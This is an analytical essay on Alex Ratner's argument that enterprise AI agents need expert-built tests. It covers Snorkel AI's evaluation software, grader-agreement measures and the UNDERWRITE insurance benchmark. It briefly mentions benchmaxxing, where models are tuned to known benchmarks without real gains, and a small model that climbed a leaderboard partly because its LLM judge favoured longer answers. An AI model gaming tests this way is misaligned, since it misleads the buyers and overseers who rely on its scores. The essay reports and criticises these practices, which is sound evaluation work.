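# Alex Ratner on Evaluating and Trusting AI in Companies

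## What Ratner argues

Alex Ratner is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Snorkel AI, a company that makes data for training and testing AI systems. He took his doctorate at Stanford under Christopher Ré, started the open-source project Snorkel there, and is an affiliate assistant professor at the University of Washington. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020), Ratner and Ré noticed that even Google and Microsoft struggled to get enough hand-labelled examples to train their models. They therefore asked experts for rules of thumb. A radiologist, for example, would name the shapes on an X-ray that point to cancer, and software would combine many such imperfect rules to label the images. In a project with Stanford Hospital, labelling that had once taken person-years took hours. The company came out of this work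 in 2020, and Snorkel AI (2026) put its own valuation at $3.5 billion when it raised $350 million that September. Ratner uses the term data-centric AI for the underlying idea that the data people feed into a model limit it more than its design does. A team that wants a coding agent to handle COBOL in hospital systems therefore gathers data about COBOL in hospital systems rather than inventing a new architecture.

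Since then he has applied the same idea to testing. He argues that a company cannot tell from general test scores whether an AI system will do the company's work, and that people who know the work must help build the tests. He also argues that a lack of proof that AI is reliable keeps it out of high-stakes jobs.

Most of the discussion relies on four terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that people use to compare AI systems. An agent is an AI system that takes several steps and uses tools such as databases or software to finish a task. For example, it might look up an order, read the refund policy and then issue the refund. An environment is the set of simulated files, tools, rules and users that an agent works with during a test. LLM-as-a-judge means using one large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to grade the output of another.

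On the podcast Chain of Thought, Ratner used a school analogy to explain how these pieces fit together. A multiple-choice exam needs only questions and an answer key. If the student writes a book report using the library computer, the examiner must supply the desk and the computer (the environment), the assignment, perhaps a model report, a marking guide and somebody to do the marking. The marking guide is a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading the work.

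### The argument, claim by claim

Ratner has made his case piecemeal, in talks and posts from 2024 to 2026. In order of date, it runs as follows.

1. A convincing demonstration is not yet a usable system. This was the theme of a summit conversation in January 2024 with Alex Taylor of the insurer QBE, under the name of the "last mile": the work between a good demonstration and a system reliable enough for daily use. QBE's venture arm later invested in Snorkel.

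2. AI systems should not write and mark their own exams. On 29 May 2025 Ratner published Snorkel AI's *Building the data development platform for specialized AI* (2025), a post that also launched two products. He asks readers to imagine a standardized test for which the students write the questions, grade the papers and work out for themselves what to study next. That, he writes, is largely the state of AI evaluation. His remedies match the three faults: test cases that fit the company's own use, graders that follow the company's own standards, and slices, which are labelled subsets of the test that show where the errors fall. He considers off-the-shelf LLM-as-a-judge methods too inaccurate for specialized work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to machine grading, since the judge can be a different model from the one under test, and checking an answer against a good rubric is often easier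 than producing the answer. But Ratner wants automatic graders too. He objects to a loop into which nobody puts any outside knowledge, and he compares it to asking a person who knows nothing of ancient Sumerian theology to write a curriculum in it and then learn from that.

3. Companies will deploy agents only when they trust them as much as human experts. The same post makes this a condition and adds a bolder forecast: learning from the public internet alone cannot produce that trust, however advanced the underlying models become. In a statement on the company's funding round that month, which Coverager's *Snorkel AI raises $100 million* carried, he said that specialized agents for companies "aren't ready for production in most settings."

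4. People can build agents faster than they can measure them. Ratner calls this the evaluation gap, and his fullest spoken account of it is the interview that Bronsdon (2026), in *Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap*, published on 29 April. He offers it as a hypothesis that many share. Part of the trouble is the number and complexity of the things that models now do. The rest is what researchers call the jagged frontier: strengths and weaknesses turn up where people do not expect them. Ratner likes the story of an early research programme that gave the whole of computer vision to one student as a summer project, because even babies can see, while the others worked on mathematics and chess. Contest problems in mathematics and programming are hard for people, but they are self-contained and easy to check, and models have mastered them. In April 2026, he said, a duller software job with messy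 instructions and many steps might still defeat an agent.

5. Reliability comes from a repeated cycle of expert judgment, realistic data and measured change. In May 2026 Microsoft's *How Snorkel AI helps enterprises build AI agents they can trust* set out what Ratner calls a "minimal reliable agent loop." Experts decide what counts as good work, the data mirror real tasks down to the odd cases and compliance rules, and the team tests every change. Microsoft's example is a global bank's agent for extracting information from contracts. The demonstration impressed people, but accuracy was about 25 percent when legal and banking experts tried real inquiries. After the team rebuilt the tests and the training data, the agent reached 95 percent "expert acceptance." Accuracy and acceptance are different measures, so the two figures do not add up to a gain of seventy points, and Microsoft sells the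 cloud service on which the agent runs.

6. To specify the data is to specify most of the product. This comes from a talk in June 2026 at @Scale, an engineering conference, and the wording belongs to the company's write-up, Snorkel AI's *Agentic AI evaluation* (2026), which is a paraphrase. For a chatbot, a test question was a prompt and an expected response. For an agent it may include a specialist task, a simulated hospital record system or code repository, and checks on the steps along the way as well as on the result. A team that has written all this down has settled what the agent must do, where it must do it and what good work looks like. Testing then moves from the end of a project to its beginning, and the engineers cannot do it without the people who know the job.

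Ratner's remark about contest problems implies that published scores disproportionately cover what models do best, even if nobody intends to make the models look good. Models learn fastest in subjects where a machine can check the answer, because developers can then reward right answers automatically during training. Benchmarks are also easiest to write in those subjects.

### Three axes of difficulty

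Ratner and his colleagues use three axes to describe how far a test can fall short of the job: the complexity of the environment and its inputs, the autonomy horizon, and the complexity of the output. All three appear in the April interview and in the abstract for the June talk, Ratner (2026), in *Observability*. The most detailed written version is Snorkel AI's February essay *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026), by Vincent Sunn Chen, a member of Snorkel's founding team.

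One test for a coding agent is a one-paragraph puzzle that gives a list of meeting times and asks for the smallest number of rooms that will hold all the meetings. The paragraph contains everything the agent needs. The agent answers once, and a unit test, a small program that compares the result with the correct one, grades the answer.

The environment becomes complex when the agent works in a company and has to fix room-booking software that sometimes books a room twice. The agent has to find its way through a large codebase, internal tools and guidelines, a queue of tickets, and messages in which a product manager only partly explains what the software should do. Chen adds tools that fail at random, reviewers who know things that nobody has written down, and colleagues changing the same code at the same time. A realistic test has to reproduce much of this, so someone has to build a miniature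 company before running it.

The autonomy horizon is how far an agent can go on its own before it becomes unreliable. Ratner treats it mainly as the number of steps, but he also includes whether the goal changes along the way. For example, halfway through the repair, the product manager might decide that a cancelled meeting must free its room at once, which makes a choice the agent made in the first hour wrong. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark from the Wisconsin laboratory of Snorkel's chief scientist Fred Sala, tests coding agents on changing requirements like this. Length matters even when the goal stays the same, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per step, that is about 90 percent over ten steps and 37 percent over a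 hundred. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the formula is too pessimistic, and Chen therefore wants benchmarks to measure recovery from errors too.

The last axis concerns the agent's output. The finished repair may consist of changed code, new documentation and a plan for moving old bookings across. A unit test can check that the software no longer double-books rooms, but not whether the next programmer will understand the code. The examiner needs style checks, milestones and a rubric for that. Chen would also score whether the agent admits uncertainty and stops or asks when it should, for instance before it deletes bookings. Ratner's own example of a hard output is a thirty-page legal research report with fifty citations, which even people find difficult to grade.

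The axes conflict, which complicates the remedy. Grading with a rubric requires more interpretation than grading with an answer key. As a test gets closer to real work, its grades depend more on judgment, and if a language model makes those judgments, it reintroduces the weakness Ratner complained of in 2025. Ratner proposes checking the grader against experts, which takes time. He estimates that review and quality control already take up 40 to 50 percent of the time Snorkel spends on a data point or environment.

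### From company tests to open benchmarks

In the spring of 2025, Ratner still spoke mostly about generative AI in general and about each company's own tests. The abstract of his keynote that April, in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Alex Ratner*, criticizes evaluation tools for overly generic results and recommends using criteria that fit the business and getting feedback from its experts. It does not mention agents. Eight weeks later, agents were the main subject of the May post.

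Public benchmarks took on a larger role in 2026, when Chen's February essay launched Open Benchmarks Grants, a programme that funds them. Snorkel had already released an open benchmark dataset alongside the May 2025 post. Ratner still supported company-specific tests. He told Bronsdon that public benchmarks are critical for moving the field forward but cannot be the only tool, and he listed private and use-case-specific tests alongside them.

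One objection to public tests is benchmaxxing, which means tuning a model to score well on known benchmarks without a matching gain in real use. Ratner agrees that this happens, but argues that overusing a tool does not reduce its value, and that benchmarks should become harder to game and change more often. His argument holds for a laboratory that uses a benchmark to find weaknesses. It is less convincing for a company choosing between two products by their published scores, because an inflated score misleads that buyer even if the benchmark remains useful to researchers.

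He discussed the same subject at the HumanX conference in San Francisco, which HumanX's *Alex Ratner* dates to 6–9 April 2026. In GAEA Talks' *Why Data Decides Who Wins AI with Snorkel CEO Alex Ratner*, recorded there, he advises listeners to take his belief in a rising need for benchmarks with "a slight grain of salt", since he has a commercial stake in building them. He also says that some 90 percent of the data Snorkel builds has to be hard for the model, because customers do not pay for questions it can already answer. Snorkel's staff therefore see AI fail constantly, so their experience is good evidence of where models are weak but not of how often they fail in ordinary use.

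According to a summary printed above that transcript, understanding where AI fails "is now a safety question," though Ratner does not use the phrase in the conversation. He says that knowing where AI is and isn't ready to deploy is critical for safety and for improving the models. His examples are a lawyer who files a court document with invented citations and a patient who receives a dangerous answer to a medical question. He distinguishes these from the fear that a model might itself threaten people. Safety in this sense means not relying on a system where it is weak, and a company could work towards it with the same tests it uses to decide on a purchase.

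### Four premises and what would test them

The case rests on four premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

Ratner argues that measurement lags behind capability, a claim that covers two situations requiring different evidence. In one, agents do useful work that no benchmark covers, so the tests understate their capability or miss it altogether. Comparing the tasks companies use agents for with the tasks in current benchmarks would reveal this. In the other, an agent scores above 90 percent on the relevant tests and then disappoints in use, so the tests overstate its capability. Showing this requires scores and field results for the same system. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. The speed at which this happens is also relevant, but it is weaker evidence because an old test can saturate while new and harder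 ones keep pace with capability.

Ratner argues that general scores do not transfer to a company's own work. An obvious test is to run a dozen models on a public benchmark and on one company's private tasks, then compare the models' scores and rankings. If the scores differ but the ranking stays the same, the company can still use the public scores to choose which model to buy, but not to judge whether that model is good enough to use. If the ranking changes too, the company can't use the public scores for either purpose. Ratner's argument requires only that the scores differ, but much of the practical advice people draw from it depends on the ranking changing.

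Ratner argues that experts must help build the tests. To check this, one group could build a test with specialists while another built a cheaper one with a language model and no specialists. The better test would be the one that more accurately predicted what customers or senior staff later thought of the system. Ratner says that even experts may guess wrongly about where a model will have trouble, so they have to probe it with software. His forecast about public internet data is harder to check now than it was in 2025. He says Snorkel supplies nearly all the major AI laboratories, so a general model that performs well in a specialist field may owe its success to expert data that its developer bought.

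Ratner's argument assumes that doubtful reliability holds back deployment. Companies also stop AI projects because of cost, security, law, awkward old software or a lack of visible benefit, and Microsoft's account says that pilots stall without quick proof of value. A survey in which managers name reliability as their main worry would give the premise some support. Records of cancelled projects would give more, and the best evidence would be a comparison showing that companies deploy more agents after improving their testing. Bronsdon's notes to the interview state the premise more strongly than Ratner does. They say that the measurement gap keeps most company agents at the demonstration stage, while Ratner says that it can stop a company from using AI "responsibly" in high-stakes work. He also says that people already use agents in complex settings that nobody has properly measured. If so,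 poor measurement does not always prevent deployment. Some companies use agents without knowing how reliable they are, and a count of agents in use would not reveal that problem.

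## What companies that deploy AI report

Ratner compared AI evaluation to students marking their own exams to introduce Snorkel Evaluate. Companies use this software to build a private benchmark for one of their AI applications, along with automatic graders that they check against their own experts. Snorkel launched it in May 2025 together with Expert Data-as-a-Service, in which a network of outside specialists writes test and training data to order. Snorkel AI's *User Guide v26.1* (March 2026) still uses the name, but mostly presents evaluation as a function of the company's wider Data Development Platform.

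### How the software works

Snorkel's running example is a chatbot that answers questions about medical insurance. The team first gathers questions it wants the chatbot to handle well from logs of real enquiries, experts, or a language model. It uploads them with the chatbot's answers, and may add a reference answer and the documents the chatbot looked up. The questions stay the same when the chatbot changes, so the team can compare versions. A team evaluating an agent uploads traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agent did. A grader can then mark a single step, such as fetching a document, separately from the final answer. One dataset holds fewer than 1,000 traces, each with fewer than 100 steps.

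Next, the team and its experts decide what makes an answer acceptable. A criterion can be broad, such as correctness, or narrow, such as a ban on personal data. It can be scored yes or no, or on a range of grades, which is 0 to 4 by default. Each criterion has its own grader, which Snorkel calls an evaluator. An evaluator can be a language model with written instructions, a short program, or a ready-made classifier, such as one that detects toxic language. Snorkel supplies default evaluators for correctness, completeness and safety, which run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and tells users to adapt them.

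Experts then mark a sample of the answers on the same scale as the grader. If several experts mark one answer, the software can take the majority label, breaking ties at random. Snorkel suggests running the graders once before this step so the team can see where to best use its experts' time.

The software then compares the two sets of marks. If the expert gives an answer the mark *s* and the grader gives it *e*, their agreement on that answer is 1 − |*s* − *e*| / *m*, where *m* is the largest difference the scale allows. The overall score is the average agreement across all answers. On a yes-or-no criterion, this is the share of answers on which the two agree. On the 0-to-4 scale, marks that differ can still earn partial credit, so a grader that is always one point off scores 75 percent without ever matching the expert.

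On the screen where users write the judge's instructions, the same label, "Eval/GT agreement", refers instead to a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. Kappa can differ greatly from the raw agreement rate. If 90 percent of answers are good and a grader approves everything, it agrees with the expert 90 percent of the time, but its kappa is zero.

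To improve the grader, a developer reads the cases where it and the expert disagree, rewrites the instructions and runs it again. Snorkel recommends doing this on one part of the data and confirming the result on another, because the instructions can end up fitting just the examples the developer read. The software supports only one part for traces, however, so a team testing an agent has to arrange the second check itself. Once a grader agrees well enough with the experts, the team can use it on each new version of the chatbot without new expert labels. Snorkel advises bringing the experts back for ambiguous errors and before release. That seems wise, since a new version may make new kinds of mistakes that nobody has checked the grader on.

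Finally, a table gives the average mark and the agreement with experts for each slice and criterion. An insurer might find that its grader is dependable on most questions but not on those in Spanish, and keep people checking the Spanish ones.

"Specialized" describes the instructions and the labels more than the underlying model. Snorkel has also tried a different method called the "quality model", a small neural network that data scientists train on experts' accept-or-reject decisions. An undated Snorkel AI product page offers it as part of Snorkel Flow, the company's earlier platform. But Snorkel AI's *LLM evaluation in enterprise applications* (2024) says that for many organizations, a good prompt written with experts is enough to make a large general model a reliable stand-in for those experts. The same post gives an example of why the checking matters. Snorkel's researchers had trained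 a small open model that rose quickly on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard judged by a language model. They found that it did well partly because the judge favored longer answers, whether or not the extra length added anything.

### Two customers and their graders

In the launch post, Snorkel AI gives results for two early customers. Rox, a startup that makes AI agents for sales teams, had been using a basic LLM-as-a-judge that was right 75 percent of the time. Its new specialized evaluators were right more than 99 percent of the time, and according to the post, Rox trusted them enough to release an important feature for outgoing email. The other customer, one of the five largest telecommunications companies, was building a customer service agent. Its basic judges averaged 55 percent accuracy, and in under a week it had evaluators that averaged 88 percent.

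All four figures measure the grader. They do not show how good Rox's emails were or whether the telecommunications company's agent improved. A better grader can still be very useful. Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 emails, of which 100 are bad, and that a grader is equally accurate on good and bad ones. At 75 percent accuracy, it passes 25 bad emails and wrongly flags 225 good ones. At 99 percent, it passes 1 bad email and wrongly flags 9 good ones. An employee who reads every flagged email would read 300 in the first case, three-quarters of them good, and 108 in the second, nearly all of them bad.

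The weaker grader also gives a misleading measure of the agent's performance. The table applies the same example to the accuracy figures from the telecommunications case. The last column shows how much of the improvement the team would see if the share of good emails actually rose from 90 to 95 percent.

| Grader accuracy | Bad emails passed | Good emails flagged | Share approved (truly good: 90%) | Visible part of a 5-point gain |
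|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45 | 405 | 54.0% | 0.5 points |
| 75% | 25 | 225 | 70.0% | 2.5 points |
| 88% | 12 | 108 | 80.4% | 3.8 points |
| 99% | 1 | 9 | 89.2% | 4.9 points |

A team whose grader is right 55 percent of the time could make its agent much better and hardly notice. This is the strongest support for Ratner's complaint about off-the-shelf judges, if the reported figures mean what they appear to mean.

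Snorkel does not give enough detail to settle that. It does not say how many outputs the experts labelled. If Rox's figure came from 100 emails, 99 percent means one error, and the true accuracy could easily be 95 percent. Snorkel also does not give the share of bad outputs. If only one email in a hundred was bad, a grader that approved everything would also score 99 percent. The scale is not described either, and 55 percent is close to chance on a yes-or-no question but well above chance for an exact match on a five-point scale. Finally, Snorkel does not explain how the basic judges were prompted. Since Snorkel itself thinks careful prompting is often enough, some of the gain may have come from work that a diligent team could have done without the product.

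The Rox case is still relevant to the premise that doubts about reliability hold back deployment, because Rox improved its testing and then released something. But it is a single case, reported by the seller, and nobody knows what Rox would have done without the improved testing.

Snorkel's user guide also reports a result for an AI system itself, apparently the bank agent from Microsoft's account, though the guide describes both the 25 and 95 percent figures as accuracy. The bank used Snorkel's platform to extract metadata and add it to its documents, which the agent then searched, and the guide attributes the gain to this metadata. If this is the same project, testing exposed the problem and better-labelled documents fixed much of it.

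### What holds agents back

In its launch press release, Snorkel AI cites a Gartner forecast that organizations without scalable AI data practices would abandon over 60 percent of their AI projects through 2026. The forecast concerns data practices in general, so it is weak support for a claim about testing.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The team, mostly from universities, with members from IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, held in-depth interviews on 20 agent systems between April and November 2025. It also ran a survey, advertised at agent-building events, in an online course and through professional networks. The main results cover the 86 of 306 respondents who worked on systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

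Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the top challenge in developing agents. The supporting survey question asked 29 people to rank five categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment", and 11 of them (38 percent) put "core technical performance" first. That category combines reliability with scalability, speed of response and computing resources. Five people chose compliance and user trust, one chose transparency and governance, and the other 12 chose either data and model integrity or system integration and validation. Even if the 29 had been a random sample, the true share putting core technical performance first could lie anywhere between about 23 and 56 percent.

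The categories also fit Ratner's argument badly. One puts "testing and validation" with old software and security, and another puts "user trust" with privacy law. Someone who fully agreed with Ratner could reasonably have ranked any of three categories first. The respondents had also all put their agents into use, so even the problems they ranked first hadn't stopped them, and the result can't show why other projects failed.

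Pan and colleagues find that companies get agents into production despite reliability problems by restricting what the agents may do. In 16 of the 20 cases they studied through interviews, the agent follows a workflow that people laid out in advance. For example, one AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another agent diagnoses faults in computer systems but only writes reports, and engineers decide what to change. In the survey, 68 percent of the agents in use run for at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47 percent for at most four. About half serve the company's own employees, so staff can catch a mistake before a customer sees it.

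This counts against Ratner's statement that companies will not deploy agents until they trust them as much as human experts. Companies do deploy agents they trust less, but they give them narrower jobs and have somebody check the work. Ratner could answer that he meant agents that act autonomously where the stakes are high. On that reading the study hardly contradicts him, because it contains few such agents. The only one free to explore without constraints worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where it could do no damage. The interviews suggest that doubts about reliability limit how much companies let an agent do alone, more than they determine whether companies use one.

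The evidence fits Ratner's claims about measurement better. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Some teams lacked public data in their field, and two needed months to collect and label their own. Another had to adapt its agent to each client's tools and dialogue, which made a standard test impractical. Because of gaps in testing, seven of the 20 teams had to depend on expert review while they built test sets from scratch. The insurance team learns of some errors only through financial losses or delays to a patient's approval. Pan and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may explain why companies favour uses where they can simply time the work. Eighty percent of respondents wanted their agents to raise productivity, and 12 percent wanted them to reduce risk.

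The teams' own solutions also look much like Snorkel's. Several began with a set of expert-approved questions and answers, collected real interactions, and expanded the set with expert review. Of 31 survey respondents, 74 percent used human checks and 52 percent used automatic checks by a model. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge paired it with people, for example by sending its low-confidence judgments to experts and spot-checking the rest. So practitioners outside Snorkel also think an LLM judge needs expert review. But these teams had managed without a standard platform, so their experience doesn't show that companies need to buy one.

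Other obstacles appear beside reliability, though the study does not measure them all equally well:

- **Integration.** In five of the 20 cases, old systems and the security and compliance rules around them limited what the agent could do or where the company could use it.
- **Speed.** The survey asked directly whether slow responses were a barrier. About 15 percent, four people out of 27, chose the answer that covered both an agent they could not deploy until it was faster and one whose speed was the first thing to fix afterwards. For teams building voice agents it was the main difficulty.
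- **Cost.** Interviewed teams mostly thought the cost of running a model negligible next to the salaries of doctors or senior engineers. A few with very heavy workloads disagreed and used open models.
- **Security.** Teams ranked it below the quality of the output, although 69 percent of the agents retrieve confidential data. They mostly handled it with the same restrictions that limit the harm from errors.
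- **Organization.** The ranking question had no option for a missing budget, an unconvinced manager or a project that brought no visible benefit. The study therefore cannot tell whether these matter more than reliability.

The interviews date from the time of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and companies may have loosened the limits on steps since then. However, one team had to keep old models running because its prompts and tests were fitted so closely to them that an upgrade could break the agent.

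### Snorkel's interest in the answer

Snorkel sells both things Ratner tells companies they need, evaluation and expert data, but the balance between them has changed. In May 2025 he described the company's mission as helping every enterprise turn its expertise into specialized AI. When it announced its September 2026 funding round, Snorkel AI called itself "the frontier AI data lab". Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, reports that Snorkel switched in 2025 from software that helps developers make training data to finished datasets. Tens of thousands of experts now write tasks for Snorkel, which supplies the tasks along with rubrics and simulated workplaces.

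The reported revenue figures are consistent. Deutscher quotes Ratner as saying that the annualized run rate had passed $375 million that week. 張 (2026), in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*, relays Ratner's Reuters interview and gives both that figure and a rate above $350 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Ratner's claim of more than eighteenfold growth fits these numbers. However, a run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so a company that grew this fast almost certainly took in much less than $375 million over the previous twelve months. The starting date is also imprecise. Ratner counts from the launch of the data service "nearly a year ago", but Snorkel had announced its general availability sixteen months earlier.

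張 lists AI laboratories, large cloud companies, other businesses and the US government as customers, and says the laboratories' demand for complex data and environments drove the funding round. Neither report breaks revenue down by customer, but Snorkel now seems to depend more on AI developers continuing to buy data that experts helped to make than on ordinary companies testing their chatbots properly. Ratner's forecasts about data therefore deserve at least as much suspicion as his advice on testing. He told Reuters that for the foreseeable future people would have a part in all the data the laboratories use, and that all of it would also need automation, which is the combination Snorkel sells.

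The Rox figures may still be accurate despite his interest, and people who build graders for a living are likely to know how graders fail. But his interest does affect which results reach the public. Snorkel chose the two customers it wrote about in its launch post, and it would probably have left out a customer whose evaluators had not improved. Some of its best-known users are not neutral either. The bank BNY, which Snorkel says uses its platform in production, is also one of its investors. AI laboratories buy Snorkel's training data, so whenever Snorkel compares leading models on a benchmark, it is also grading its customers' products.

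## Tests on expert-built business tasks

Snorkel's customer stories leave out most of what a reader would need to check them, but its research on insurance gives much more. Snorkel AI's *Evaluating AI agents for insurance underwriting* (June 2025) introduced a benchmark for agents that help underwriters, who decide whether an insurer should cover an applicant and on what terms. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) calls the benchmark UNDERWRITE and reports how 13 models did on it. All five authors work at Snorkel.

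### A fictional insurer

The researchers invented a company, All National Insurance, and wrote rules for which businesses it will cover. The agent assists an underwriter handling a small firm's application. It can read the rules, query a database of nine tables, and look up descriptions of the tables and tools. Several tools overlap, and their descriptions do not make clear which to use. GPT-4.1 plays the underwriter, who reveals at most two facts about the applicant in each reply. Without that limit, the simulated underwriter tended to volunteer everything at once, so the test could not have shown whether an agent asks good questions.

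In each task, the agent must do one of six things: say whether the insurer wants this type of business, find the applicant's industry code, decide whether the applicant counts as a small business, propose policy limits, propose deductibles, or suggest other products to offer. GPT-4.1 generated 3,000 fictional applicants to supply the details, and the researchers ran each model on 300 tasks.

The small-business question is one of the hard ones. The US Small Business Administration sets a size limit for each industry, in employees for some industries and in revenue for others. The database lists these limits under the 2012 edition of the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), but the agent's main table of codes is the 2022 edition. The agent therefore has to:

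1. ask what the company does and find its 2022 code;
2. convert that code to its 2017 equivalent with one table, and the 2017 code to its 2012 equivalent with another;
3. look up the 2012 code to see whether the limit concerns employees or revenue;
4. ask the underwriter for that number and compare it with the limit.

An agent that skips the conversion may read the wrong row and still give a confident answer.

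Experts with the Chartered Property Casualty Underwriter qualification judged whether the tasks were realistic. They accepted 55 percent in the first round. Among other things, they pointed out that a task could make sense for one applicant but not another, which the researchers had not anticipated. The acceptance rate rose to 88 percent after the researchers changed how they generated tasks, and only accepted tasks went into the benchmark. The experts also reviewed the whole system in a 15-minute open session and a 30-minute session on the rules and data. Dsouza and colleagues say these sessions saved them further rounds of reviewing individual tasks.

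The 55 percent figure is good evidence that developers working from a language model's drafts produce many tasks that specialists find unrealistic. It does not show that the models would have scored differently on those tasks. Snorkel could test this by running the same models on the rejected tasks, but the study reports no such comparison.

### What the models got right

An agent passed a task if its final answer matched a reference answer that the researchers had derived from the insurer's rules. A language model compared the answers, and it agreed with a human annotator on more than 95 percent of a held-out sample of 100 conversations. Scores ranged from 30 percent to about 90 percent. Dsouza and colleagues report the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 88.3 percent in the text and 90.3 percent in the results table, a difference of six tasks. Either figure puts it ahead of GPT-5 and Grok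 4, which both scored 83.3 percent. The study gives no score for human underwriters, so readers can't tell whether 90 percent is better or worse than a person would do.

Some low scores were due in large part to the software around the model. The researchers' program ended a conversation if the agent sent an empty reply or showed computer code to the underwriter. It cut off 24 percent of Kimi K2 Instruct's conversations, nearly all because of code, and the model scored 56.7 percent. If every unfinished conversation counted as wrong, Kimi was right in about 75 percent of those it finished, slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score of 72.7 percent. A company that filtered out the code might get much better results from Kimi than its rank suggests. Gemini's score also varies, and is 56.3 percent on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite* for the public version of the benchmark.

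In 32 percent of conversations, at least one of the agent's tool calls, such as a faulty database query, produced an error. These errors had little to do with whether the final answer was right. Recovery was more closely related to correct answers. On the five task types where the researchers could measure recovery, the correlation between a correct answer and a later successful call to the same tool ranged from 0.41 to 0.84. This supports Chen's proposal that benchmarks should score recovery as well as errors.

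All National Insurance sells six kinds of policy, but when asked to recommend products, two small models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, named some that it does not sell in 58 to 66 percent of their answers. These products are all common elsewhere in the industry, which suggests that the models used general knowledge of insurance and ignored the company's list. An underwriter in a hurry could easily miss such a mistake, since the advice would be sensible at another insurer. The researchers first tried a general detector for invented facts, but it also flagged many harmless statements, so they used one that only checks product names against the list. The figure therefore leaves out every other kind of invention.

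### Succeeding every time

An average score does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Dsouza and colleagues therefore also report pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in every one of *k* attempts. If the agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ* on each independent attempt, and there are *N* tasks, then

pass^k = (*p*₁^k + *p*₂^k + … + *p*_N^k) / *N*.

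With *k* = 1, pass^k is the same as pass@1, the ordinary score for a single attempt. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of solving each task, its chance of solving a given task four times in a row is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so its pass^4 is 24 points lower than its pass@1. If it instead always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, both scores are 90 percent. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent is equally likely to solve every task.

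The success rates of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by roughly 20 percent when they had to solve a task in all four attempts instead of just one. Dsouza and colleagues do not make clear whether they mean percentage points, but a model that starts near 90 percent would end up at about 70 percent either way. An agent that always solved half the tasks, and solved each of the others 80 percent of the time, would have almost the same results. Much of Claude's failure on this benchmark was therefore intermittent. On CAR-bench, a benchmark from outside Snorkel, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly failed on the same tasks each time. According to the *Dev Set Leaderboard*, it solved 67 percent of tasks in a single attempt and 58 percent in all three attempts. If it had had a 67 percent chance of solving every task, the second figure would have been about 30 percent.

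A second attempt or a second model may catch an intermittent failure, but a persistent one needs better instructions, better data or a person. An insurer normally processes an application once, so an agent with 90 percent accuracy makes ten mistakes in a hundred applications, whatever its pass^4. Pass^4 is more useful to a manager deciding which types of task to leave unsupervised, because an agent that passed a task yesterday may fail it today.

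### Surprising answers

Ratner thinks general models struggle with knowledge that belongs to one company. To examine this, the researchers gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the details of each task and its correct answer, but not the insurer's rules or data. Both models then rated from 1 to 5 how surprising the answer was, where a surprising answer differs from what a model would predict from common industry knowledge. The researchers compared the average of the two ratings with the accuracy of all the models.

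Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, was right on nearly all the least surprising tasks but on 66 percent of the most surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 92 percent to 88 percent. This evidence has some weaknesses because the two raters agreed only modestly (a rank correlation of 0.34), and tasks with surprising answers may also take more steps, which would make them harder for another reason. Still, Haiku's fall of about a third is too large to ignore, and it fits the mistakes with invented products.

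Sonnet's result is awkward for Ratner because the model had no experience with All National Insurance, a fictional company, and managed by reading its manual. If stronger general models keep closing the gap in this way, a company may only need to wait for the next release and supply its documents. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, add some support from outside Snorkel. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they had not trained on insurance data, made the right decision in 92 percent of 500 cases from Snorkel's underwriting dataset, and in 96 percent when a second copy of the model criticized its draft. The number of risky applicants it would wrongly have insured fell from 18 to 5. Their study is not a replication, because their description of the data includes premium calculations, which are not among Snorkel's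 six task types. Their human baseline is 100 percent by definition, since the underwriters' decisions were the answer key.

But only a test like this one could have shown which model would cope. Haiku did at least as well as Sonnet on the least surprising tasks, so a company that tested only ordinary industry knowledge would reasonably have bought Haiku, the cheaper model. On the most surprising tasks, Haiku scored 22 points lower. I think this is the study's most useful result for a buyer. It supports Ratner's advice to test on the company's own rules more strongly than it supports his forecast that general models will not earn experts' trust.

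### Harder versions

The first version of the benchmark did not stay difficult for long. Snorkel has archived it, and GPT-5.4 has the top score, 91 percent. The automatic judge for the public version agreed with human annotators on 94.5 percent of a balanced sample of 200 conversations. If it errs equally often on right and wrong answers, a perfect agent would score 94.5 percent, and a score of 91 percent would mean that about 96 percent of the answers were right, leaving almost no room to measure further improvement. Snorkel had also put the dataset online, so later models may have been trained on it.

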